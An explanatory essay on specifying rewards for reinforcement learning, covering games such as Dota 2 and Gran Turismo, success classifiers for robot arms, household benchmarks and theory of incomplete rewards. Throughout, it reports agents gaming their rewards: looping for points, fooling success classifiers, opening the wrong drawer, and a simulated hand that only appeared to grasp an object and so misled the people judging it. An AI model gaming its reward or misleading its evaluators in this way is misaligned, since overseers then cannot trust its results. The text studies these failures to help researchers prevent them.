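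Another method is intrinsic motivation, which adds a reward for something like novelty or surprise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most such methods still fail to score any points in Montezuma's Revenge. Its own method made useful progress within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for an older one. Added rewards can also have loopholes of their own. The "noisy TV" in the title refers to a well-known one, in which an agent rewarded for surprise may stay in front of a screen of random static because it can never predict the next image.

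The original score also has a loophole. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a previously undocumented bug in the middle room of each level. If the player carries a key and jumps from a rope onto the platform where a skull rolls back and forth, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat this forever without leaving the level. The researchers wanted their agent to explore, so they had to detect the bug and discard any copy of the game in which it occurred.

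An agent that never reached a key could not have exploited this bug in Montezuma's Revenge. This fits an earlier warning from Krakovna and colleagues that a slight mistake in a reward may do no harm while algorithms are weak, because only a very good algorithm will find the strange solution that the mistake allows.

Agents also still need orders of magnitude more practice than people on games of this kind, according to Carmack's (2025) *UpperBound 25 talk notes*. Carmack, a game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, adds that researchers could make any game this hard by giving the agent its total score only at the end. He thinks that few tasks give frequent rewards, and that a commercially useful agent would have to carry out long sequences of actions for a single reward.

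### The rewards OpenAI added to Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes compete, and the first to destroy a structure called the ancient in the other's base wins. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per hero in a game of about 45 minutes. If the only reward came at the end, it would be hard to tell which of these decisions had helped.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 20 rewards and penalties besides the one for winning. These are some of them:

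| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

Killing an enemy also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, so the designers added the penalty to keep the total from becoming too large, not to discourage kills. Every reward except the one for winning shrinks as the game goes on. It is multiplied by 0.6 raised to the power of T/10, where T is the time in minutes. A barracks starts out worth more than a win, but after 45 minutes the multiplier is about 0.1, so a barracks is worth about 0.6 and a win is still worth 5.

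The designers also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes, since anything that helps one team hurts the other. Finally, they used a setting called team spirit, written τ, to control how far heroes shared their rewards:

final reward = (1 − τ) × the hero's own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, the team's average is 0.2. With τ = 0, the hero keeps the whole point. With τ = 0.5, it gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1. With τ = 1, all five get 0.2. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted heroes to play for the team, but found that a lower τ early in training gave each hero clearer information about its own fighting.

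The researchers chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes after that. They had no mathematical guarantee that the added rewards left the best strategy unchanged, but the rewards still worked. OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

Berner and colleagues trained one agent with a reward only for the result of the game. It learned slowly but, to their surprise, came to beat a hand-written program consistently. Its skill rating reached 155, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It seemed weak at the start of a game but could coordinate fights near the end. So a reward for winning was enough to teach an agent quite a lot of Dota 2. We don't know whether it could have produced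 a champion, because nobody trained that agent on the same scale.

### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

In Dota 2, the extra rewards were there to help the agent win. Sony's researchers wanted their Gran Turismo agent, GT Sophy, to win races and also to drive fairly, which the finishing order doesn't measure. Human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty after a collision. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rules are ambiguous and that the stewards' decisions depend heavily on context. The game could give the agent data on whether two cars had touched, but not on who was to blame.

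Most of the reward was easier to specify. The agent earned points for each metre of progress along the track and lost points for leaving it, hitting a wall or, on two of the three tracks, letting its tyres slip. The researchers designed the overtaking bonus to avoid loops like the one in CoastRunners, basing it on how much ground the agent gained on nearby opponents. An agent that gained five metres on an opponent received a reward, but it lost the same amount if it dropped back five metres, so it could not build up reward by passing the same car repeatedly.

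The penalty for collisions took longer to get right, as Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) recounts. The researchers first penalised every collision, whoever caused it, which sometimes made the agent too timid. When they made the penalty very large to demonstrate the effect, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

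They then tried to penalise only the collisions that were the agent's fault. They considered training a model to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. The agent found loopholes in every version. About a week before its first public race, it was pushing opponents out of the way, and expert test drivers warned that it would be disqualified.

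The solution combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for especially bad driving. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, another penalty applied to collisions that were probably the agent's fault. The small general penalty closed the loopholes, and the others discouraged the worst behaviour without making the agent too cautious to race.

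The human team won the July 2021 event by 86 points to 70. After further improvements, GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52, although it received two penalties for excessive contact in the final race. Its behavior around other cars depended on its training opponents as well as its reward function. Sony AI found that agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to avoid other cars, while agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions.

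After training, Wurman and colleagues also had a committee study test results and videos to choose the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved. The committee then considered what test drivers thought of them. The reward therefore included only part of the standard for good driving.

### A robot that plays Atari through a camera

Even a clearly defined score can be hard to obtain from outside the game, where a robot has to rely on sensors. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, built a Gran Turismo agent that races using camera views and the car's own sensors, without being given the cars' exact positions. That game is still a simulation, but Keen Technologies went further and built a robot that plays Atari games using a real joystick and a camera pointed at the screen.

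In an early version, the robot played on a commercial console. Carmack says the trickiest part of the project was reliably reading the score. His team wrote several programs for this and still worried that the programs would fail during a public demonstration. The team dropped some games because the score wasn't always visible. Yars' Revenge hides it most of the time, and Berzerk moves it around the screen. Carmack points out that people don't look at the score much while they play, so a hidden score bothers them less.

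Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) got round this problem in *Physical Atari* by replacing the console with a small computer that runs the Arcade Learning Environment, which calculates the reward from the game's score. The computer displays the reward beside the game as a square pattern, similar to a QR code, that a camera can recognise easily. One pattern means 0, another means 1 and another means −1, so the robot receives the same reward for large and small gains, as DQN did. A separate pattern changes whenever a new reward arrives, so that the robot can count two identical rewards in quick succession.

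With the reward problem solved this way, the robot learned to play six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, directly on the physical equipment. The experiments took about 145 hours and needed no human intervention. But when Javed and colleagues moved the trained policies to another robot of the same design, performance fell in every game. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but just missed the ball. Both robots had the same reward, so small physical differences alone were enough to lower performance.

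The Atari robot could use these patterns because a computer already had the score. Similar patterns could be put in a kitchen, but something would first have to work out what they should display.

### How far the premise survives

Christiano and colleagues' first premise was that deep reinforcement learning had succeeded where the reward was well specified. A program can compute the score or result of all these games exactly, at least from inside the game. But a score is well specified only for a particular purpose, because the best score may not come from the behaviour a researcher wants. The circling boat should satisfy a researcher who wants only points, but not one who wants a racing driver.

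The premise is strongest for games like Go and backgammon, where players want to win and the reward measures winning. It also holds for Atari games if the goal is to score points. It needs a qualification for Dota 2, where the result was well specified but people invented most of the reward the agent received during training. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in Gran Turismo, which the premise doesn't cover because Sony's researchers never managed to specify sportsmanship fully. That success is consistent with the premise, which is not a claim that reinforcement learning fails everywhere else.

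The Dota 2 and Gran Turismo projects both had a good way to check whether an imperfect reward was working. OpenAI could count wins, and Sony could compare lap times and ask stewards and test drivers about collisions. They could then correct the reward, or choose a different policy, before the next match. But a reliable check is not enough if the agent never reaches a reward to learn from, as the early attempts at Montezuma's Revenge showed.

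## Detecting from sensors that a table is clean or an egg is cooked

### The measurement problem

No computer in a kitchen stores a score, so a program has to work out from the robot's sensors whether the task succeeded. The reward function receives only measurements, such as a camera image, the force on the robot's wrist and the angles of its joints, and these may not be enough to determine whether a table has grease on it.

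Detecting success can be hard even when one knows exactly what one wants. A café owner may require a clean table to have no objects, crumbs, stains, grease or water on it, and may check by leaning over to catch the light and running a finger across the surface. A robot with one fixed camera can do neither.

Let o(s) be the observation the robot receives when the world is in state s. Suppose s₁ is a clean table, s₂ is the same table with a thin film of clear oil, and the camera records the same image of both, so o(s₁) = o(s₂). Any reward function r that depends only on the observation must give r(o(s₁)) = r(o(s₂)), whatever formula the designer writes. If half the tables that produce this image are oily, a program that has to classify each one as clean or dirty will be wrong about half the time. A larger network would not help, because the image does not show whether the table is oily.

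Earlier observations sometimes show what the current one doesn't. A robot that recorded oil spilling on a table ten seconds ago has evidence that the table now has a film of oil on it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that when observations leave part of the state hidden, the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations. In their Atari experiments, it depended on the last four.

### What sensors can register

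Several different things can make a table dirty, and the usual sensors register some of them much better than others:

| On the table | Camera | Force sensor in the wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Cups, letters and other objects | Yes, unless something blocks the view | Only if the arm bumps into them |
| Crumbs | Yes, if the image is sharp and the colours differ | Hardly at all |
| Stains | Usually, though wood grain and shadows can look similar | Only if they are sticky |
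| A film of grease or soap | As a change in shine, from some angles | Sometimes, as a change in drag during a wipe |
| Water | As a reflection, from some angles | Sometimes, as a change in drag during a wipe |

Robots also have joint encoders, which measure the angle of each joint. A program can use these angles to calculate whether the hand moved a cloth over the whole table, but not whether the cloth picked anything up.

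A cooked egg is harder to detect than a clean table. The white turns opaque as it cooks, so a camera can show whether the surface has set. A thermometer can measure the middle, but only at one point, and the egg keeps cooking after the robot takes the pan off the heat. A force sensor on a spatula might distinguish liquid egg from firm egg, but would probably struggle to distinguish creamy egg from slightly rubbery egg. None of these sensors measures taste. A camera can show a piece of shell on top of the egg but not one buried inside, which a person may find only by biting it.

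### How a simulator hides the problem

In a simulator, a program can check success by reading the stored state. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test agents on 100 simulated household activities. The agent receives virtual sensor signals, such as images, while a separate program compares the stored state with a goal written in a logical language, with terms such as "cooked", "stained" and "on top of". Freelance workers with no technical background wrote the goals in a visual editor, for $15 each.

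The researchers chose the activities from a survey of how Americans spend their time, keeping only those a simulator could handle realistically. They left out activities that involved other people or animals, or that depended heavily on liquids and flexible materials.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, expanded the collection to 1,000 activities and added liquids and cloth. One activity is Stanford's *clean_a_kitchen_table-0*. At the start, dust and crumbs cover the table, an oily chopping board lies on it, a rag is on the floor and a bottle of soap stands on the counter. The goal has three conditions:

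1. Dust does not cover the table.
2. Crumbs do not cover the table.
3. The chopping board is in or on the sink.

The robot can meet all three conditions and still leave the board oily, the table wet with soap and the crumbs on the floor. "Cover" also has a technical meaning. Unless the designers set a different number for a particular case, a substance covers an object when at least 50 particles of it are there, so a table with 49 crumbs passes.

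In a similar Stanford activity, *cleaning_table_after_clearing-0*, the only goal condition is that no stain covers the table. A stained table without crumbs would pass the kitchen-table check but fail this one.

Stanford's *cook_eggs-0* begins with two raw eggs in a bowl in the refrigerator and a frying pan on the stove. Its whole goal is that both eggs are cooked, which Li and colleagues define by the highest temperature the food has reached:

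T_cooked ≤ T_max < T_burnt

The minimum temperature to count as cooked depends on the food. It is 63°C for a meatball and 74°C for a chicken leg. An egg that reaches its minimum for a moment and then goes cold still counts as cooked. The simulator stores a single temperature for each object, so it cannot represent an egg with a firm edge and a runny middle. The goal also leaves out shell, texture, seasoning and whether the egg is put on a plate.

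The simulator uses simple rules instead of physics for some of the cooking. Food warms up when it is near a heat source that is switched on, and the simulator replaces fruit in the blender with finished smoothie. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that success in the earlier collection could be sudden and arbitrary. For example, opening a window a crack could change an activity from undone to done.

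These simplifications are reasonable in a benchmark, which has to grade everyone by the same rule. Because a policy needs a reward only while it is learning, a designer can also train it in simulation and then copy it to a physical robot that has only a camera. But training on these eggs would not reward the policy for learning about texture.

### Adding sensors to the scene

Engineers who train physical robots have often installed extra sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion-capture equipment for tracking objects, and accelerometers for measuring the position of a door. A designer could also put scales under a table to detect a forgotten cup, or a thermometer in an egg. This can work well in a laboratory, but each new task needs new equipment, and homes don't have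 it.

An easier option is to reward something the robot already measures. Singh and colleagues tried this for draping a cloth over a box, with a reward based on the distance between the gripper and a target position. The arm learned to move straight to the target, but no straight path drapes the cloth, so it failed the task. The gripper's position gave the robot no information about the cloth.

### Success classifiers and how a policy fools them

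To compute the reward from ordinary camera images, Singh and colleagues used a success classifier, a neural network that outputs the probability p that an image shows a completed task. The reward is the natural logarithm of p, which is about −4.6 when p is 0.01, −0.7 when p is 0.5 and almost 0 when p is 0.99. The probability often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, so the reward can also guide it there.

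The simplest version trains the classifier once, on images of successes and failures, and then trains the policy on its output. A policy can come to fool such a classifier without any intention to deceive:

1. During training, the robot tries many actions, and some produce images unlike any that the classifier was trained on.
2. The classifier's output for these images is unreliable, and for a few of them it is wrongly high.
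3. The actions that led to those images earn a high reward.
4. Training makes those actions more frequent.

A classifier that is wrong about one image in 10,000 would score very well on an ordinary test, but a policy could learn to produce that image in every attempt. Video can also mislead human judges, as OpenAI found with a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

Singh and colleagues combined two remedies. In the first, the robot periodically showed a person the image that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the person answered whether it was one. They chose these images, rather than the ones the classifier was least certain about, because a policy exploits failures that the classifier rates as successes. The second remedy, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier during learning, with images from the robot's own attempts as examples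 of failure and the person's images as examples of success. If the policy finds an image that the classifier wrongly rates as a success, that image soon becomes an example of failure.

They tested the methods on a robot arm with seven joints and a camera producing images of 84 by 84 pixels. For each task, a person supplied 80 images of success at the start. The table gives the success rates over ten trials:

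| Task | Questions asked | Training time | Both remedies | Questions only | VICE only | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the images from training, so the method needed little human time. Ten trials per task is a small test, but a difference between 0% and 100% is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a camera can show the results of all three tasks. If a film of oil doesn't show up in an image, the person labelling it can't see the oil either, so the label adds no information about it.

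### Classifiers in recent robot training

Engineers still use this approach. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm at NVIDIA on industrial assembly tasks, including inserting computer memory. The reward is 1 when a learned success classifier scores above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. A person watches and can take over by guiding the arm by hand.

*GroundedDream* (2026) trains a policy partly on imagined attempts, which are videos that a neural network predicts from the robot's actions, and uses a classifier to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In a simulator, where the correct answers were available, the classifier was right about 468 of 500 attempts. It rejected 8 of the 276 successes and accepted 24 of the 224 failures, so most of its errors were the kind that a policy can exploit. For physical robots, the researchers had 80 attempts per task and kept 15 of them for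 testing the classifier, so one mistake changes its measured accuracy by almost seven percentage points. They counted their final results from what the robots actually did, without relying on the classifier.

A classifier's errors matter more as the robot improves. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of attempts, and the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of failures and rejects 3% of successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, the classifier will accept one of the ten failures and reject about 30 of the 990 successes. Most of the attempts it marks as failures will be successes, so these labels do little to help the policy correct its remaining mistakes.

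Researchers have also built general-purpose models that score robot videos against a written instruction, so nobody has to train a classifier for each task. *Robometer* (2026) introduced one such model and tested an earlier one, RoboReward, in cluttered scenes. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot trained on its scores often dropped corn into the dish rack instead of the pot.

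Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a similar fault in Robometer. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but Robometer also gave high scores when it opened the upper one. The researchers trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Reward used in training | Succeeded | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
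|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of the drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rate and the usual test of accuracy both overstate how well Robometer's score worked. In simulation, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most failures achieved very little, and Robometer easily distinguished these from successes, which raised the average.

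Successes and wrong drawers both increase because training shifts the policy from low-scoring attempts towards higher-scoring ones. The simulated robot started with about 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. If training doubled the weight of the two outcomes that score well, the weights would become 34, 28 and 69, which add up to 131. Successes would then rise to 26% and wrong drawers to 21%. In the experiment they rose to about 27% and 25%.

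Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect by redrawing each video with the other objects back in their starting positions and scoring it again, so that an open upper drawer no longer counted as progress. On the physical arm, the resulting policy opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. But redrawing the scene requires knowing where everything is, which is easy in a simulator and much harder in a kitchen.

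### Using people's ratings to improve an omelette

Researchers at the University of Cambridge relied on people to judge the taste of a robot's omelettes. The robot, described in *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Junge, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), did everything from cracking the eggs to serving. It could vary the number of shakes of salt and of pepper, the whisking time, the amount of mixing in the pan, and the cooking time, which ranged from 210 to 510 seconds. Tasters scored each omelette in whole numbers from 0 to 10 for flavour, appearance and texture.

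A statistical method called Bayesian optimisation used the scores to estimate which settings people would like best. This differs from the reinforcement learning described so far, because the robot did not learn how to move or how to react to the egg. The method needed very few meals because it had only five numbers to adjust. The robot made 73 omelettes in six experiments, and the researchers optimised the recipe for eight people. Junge and colleagues do not give the total number of ratings, but three scores per omelette makes at least 219, and some omelettes had several tasters.

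The ratings were difficult to use. People get full, and spreading the tasting over several days would not have solved the problem because they forget what earlier omelettes tasted like. A score also depends on the omelettes a person has already eaten and on what they expect the robot to make next. The same omelette might get a 7 after several bad ones and a 5 after several good ones. The Engineer's *robot chef prepares and cooks acceptable omelettes* quotes Fumiya Iida, the laboratory's leader, as saying that people usually judge taste in relative rather than absolute terms.

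The researchers compared two procedures for choosing and scoring omelettes. In four experiments, the robot used each set of scores to choose the next omelette, and tasters could not revise their scores. The omelettes varied little, and towards the end of one experiment the scores for flavour, appearance and texture began to rise and fall together, as if the taster was no longer judging them separately. In the other two experiments, the robot made ten omelettes with widely spaced settings, and tasters could revise their scores at any time. Both the settings and the scores varied about twice as much.

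Junge and colleagues report greater improvement with the ten-omelette procedure. However, their measure multiplies the rise in a person's scores by the variance of the settings, so it favours the procedure whose settings vary more. They also say they had too little data to analyse individual tasters. The study is good evidence that ratings can guide a recipe, but weaker evidence about how much better the omelettes became. The University of Cambridge's *Taste of the future*, an announcement of later work, calls the result a "passable omelette".

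The number of omelettes would be much harder to manage if the robot had to learn the movements too. Cooking 1,000 omelettes at six minutes each would take 100 hours, and someone would have to taste them all.

### Whether better sensors and models solve the problem

Part of the difficulty comes from the equipment. If an image 84 pixels wide shows a table one metre across, each pixel covers about 12 millimetres, and a crumb 2 millimetres wide fills less than 3% of one pixel. In an image 4,000 pixels wide, the same crumb is eight pixels across. A robot can also make hidden dirt visible by wiping the table with a clean white cloth and photographing the cloth.

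Models that interpret images have also improved. *TOPReward* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which takes images and text and responds in text, on 279 recorded robot attempts. The model had not been trained to judge robots, but it scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 96.5% of the time. A modern model could probably tell from a good photograph whether the cups were gone and the crumbs wiped up. For these visible parts of the task, the claim that nobody knows how to construct a suitable reward is weaker than it was in 2017.

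But a high score on recorded attempts doesn't guarantee a good reward, as the drawer experiment showed. The recordings contain only failures that robots have already produced, and a policy in training can find new ones. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking the attempts with the highest rewards by hand during training, as Singh and colleagues did, but this still requires a person who can recognise success.

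According to *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), a company in Wuhan planned to place 100 humanoid robots in homes. The company's promotional video shows a robot cooking tomatoes and eggs and tidying a sofa. A good demonstration is evidence that the robot can cook the dish, but to supply a reward, the company would also need a way to tell a good dish from a bad one each time.

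Better sensors will probably help least with taste. The Cambridge laboratory later built a robot that tastes food while imitating chewing, because a single reading from a blended sample misses how flavour changes in the mouth. Such a sensor could replace some of the tasting done by people, who get full and forget earlier samples. But measuring saltiness does not determine how salty an omelette should be, and Junge and colleagues found that settings chosen for one person could not simply be applied to another.

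## Listing and weighing everything that matters in a household task

Even if a kitchen robot had perfect sensors, its designer would have to decide which readings matter and how much each one matters compared with the others.

An attribute is a feature of the outcome that somebody cares about, such as the time taken or the number of broken dishes. Designers often write a reward as a weighted sum of attributes:

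reward = w₁ × (attribute 1) + w₂ × (attribute 2) + …

The weights determine how much of one attribute the robot will trade for another. If the reward subtracts 1 point for each second and 20 for each broken dish, the robot scores higher by breaking a dish whenever this saves more than 20 seconds. Omitting an attribute amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so the robot will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something else. A side effect is a change the robot causes beyond the one the designer wanted. Some side effects are harmless, but the robot has no reason to avoid one that damages an attribute the reward omits.

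The rules of a game list everything that affects the result and how much each thing counts, for example 10 points for one target and 30 for another. A similar list for a kitchen would not stay complete, because a guest, a cat or a child's drawing can arrive at any time and add something new that matters.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each dish it removes from the table, whole or broken. It loses 1 point per second and 20 points for each dish it breaks. Careful handling takes 10 seconds per dish and breaks nothing, while fast handling takes 4 seconds per dish and breaks one dish in five.

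| Points per dish | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the dish | 10 | 10 |
| Time | −10 | −4 |
| Breakage, on average | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 0 | 2 |

Training on this reward will favour rushing. If the designer halves the cost of time, careful handling wins by 5 points to 4.

Both sets of weights look reasonable, so the designer might not notice which behaviour each one produces. Fast handling saves 6 seconds per dish but breaks every fifth one, so it saves 30 seconds per broken dish. The robot will rush unless the penalty for a broken dish is at least 30 times the penalty for a second. Few people could say whether a dish is worth 30 seconds of a robot's time, and the answer would change if the dish were an heirloom or guests were waiting for dessert. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier remark that it is hard to set a meaningful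 penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

The problem of weighing outcomes remains even when designers decline to choose weights. *HomeLoop* (2026) is a benchmark in which a simulated robot works with a home's connected devices. An episode fails if the robot intervenes needlessly or misses an emergency. The researchers acknowledge that these mistakes have different consequences, but the scoring weights them equally.

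### Attributes that nobody listed

Suppose a guest leaves the table for a moment with half a meal on the plate. With the lower time penalty, the robot earns 5 points for carefully removing that plate, the same as for an empty one. Changing the three weights can't fix this, because any weights that make the robot clear the empty plates also make it take this one.

The designer could add a penalty of 15 points for removing a plate with food on it. The robot would then lose 10 points by taking the guest's plate, so it would leave the plate alone. But it would also leave the plate of a child who has refused to eat any more peas, and it would still take a half-full glass. Somebody has to think of each case before correcting the reward for it.

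*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real incident in Florida in which a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The paper argues that designers cannot feasibly anticipate every such side effect.

Changing the environment is sometimes easier than changing the reward, for example by letting the robot into the dining room only after everyone has left. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the constraints together define the task.

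Another approach is to penalise side effects in general, so that nobody has to list them. Leike and colleagues explain that most such methods compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This could discourage a robot from knocking over a vase, but clearing a table also changes things. A penalty of 3 points for every object moved would reduce the gain from taking either an empty plate or the guest's plate from 5 points to 2, so the robot would still take both.

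### Rewards for self-driving cars

Many researchers have tried to list and weigh what matters in driving, and Knox and colleagues examined the results. They identify four sources of difficulty, which they say apply widely to other tasks in the physical world:

1. Many attributes matter, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside.
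2. Many people have a stake, from passengers to cyclists and regulators, and the weight their interests deserve varies with the car and the region.
3. Researchers have no rigorous method for judging whether one reward function represents those interests better than another.
4. Much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at the end, which tempts designers to reward behaviour that seems helpful along the way.

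Knox and colleagues also propose eight checks for a reward function. Here they are with an invented failure for the table-clearing robot:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The robot earns points for keeping its gripper near the dishes |
| Order of preference | Smashing every dish earns more than leaving the table alone |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward favours a method that breaks more dishes than the household would accept |
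| Loopholes that a policy can learn | The robot puts a dish back and clears it again |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores unfinished food |
| Redundant attributes | The robot pays once for breaking a dish and again for the cost of replacing it |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the penalties until one particular robot behaves well |
| Incomplete description | A published paper leaves out the discount factor |

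A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a definite problem. The last four give only a warning.

The researchers reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping, and another two arguably did. One reward penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

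After the comparison between a crash and a parked car, which seven of the nine rewards failed, Knox and colleagues tested how much risk a reward tolerates. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway loses 900 and staying parked earns nothing. Driving and staying parked then have the same average score when 90% of trips succeed, or nine successful trips for every crash. Those nine trips and the half-finished one total 95 kilometres, so this reward favours driving as long as the car travels more than 95 kilometres per crash. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 10 million points.

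The researchers estimated how often a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. A car could crash 2,000 times as often and still count as acceptable under even the strictest of the nine published rewards. The comparison is unfair for one of the nine, which was written for a racing video game.

A practical argument for small penalties is that a large one can teach an inexperienced agent never to move, much as Sony's racing agent pulled over when its collision penalty was very high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that grows as the driving improves.

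*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reports similar problems in later work. Nine of the papers reviewed left out comfort. The simplest safety rewards applied the same penalty to a minor bump as to hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some rewards penalised hard braking, even though a car may need to brake hard to avoid a crash. These problems remained even though designers of driving rewards had traffic laws and accident statistics to guide them. Designers of household robots have much less guidance, since nobody keeps statistics on mistakes such as clearing a guest's plate too early.

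### How far an incomplete reward can lead

The harm from an omission depends partly on how far the robot can pursue its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this in a mathematical model with the following assumptions:

1. The person always prefers more of each attribute.
2. The reward increases with some of these attributes and ignores the rest.
3. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, an increase in one attribute requires a decrease in another.
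4. Each attribute has a minimum.
5. The robot keeps going until its reward is as high as the limits allow, or grows without end if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if a robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, which would get it more reward.

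Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content, but the same formulas can describe a kitchen. Suppose a household cares about speed, clear surfaces, intact dishes and the comfort of guests, and the true value is the sum of the four. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100, and none can fall below zero. The reward counts only speed and clear surfaces. With invented starting values, the robot's progress looks like this:

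| | Speed | Clear surfaces | Intact dishes | Comfort | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first because the kitchen was slow and cluttered. Later it leaves the household worse off than at the start, even though its reward kept rising.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to what must be given up for it. The second is less plausible for a robot that clears one table, because the robot can break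 only the dishes in front of it. The theorem is more worrying for a system that acts for a long time with wide powers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect a large and unknown set of things. The second is for a person to revise the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, since the robot might do great damage for a tiny gain before the first revision. It works if the robot wastes no resources, changes things slowly and always has a reward based on what the person currently cares about most. In the kitchen example, somebody who stopped the robot midway would keep the improvement.

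### Whether a simpler reward can replace the full one

Some omissions from a reward function are harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a change in policy that raises the return under one function can never lower it under the other, so the simpler function can replace the full one.

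Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the true value of each room in that order, followed by the values in a simpler reward:

| True values | Simpler reward | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | It never reverses the true order |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | It prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | It never reverses the true order |
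| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | It prefers the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, to the kitchen, worth 3 |

Even the safe cases assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does, but many learning methods use policies that choose partly at random. In the first row, for example, the reward ignores the kitchen. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else has a reward and a true value of 0.6. A policy that cleans the bedroom half the time and the kitchen every time has a true value of 1.5 but a reward of 0.5, so the simpler reward ranks it lower even though it is the better policy.

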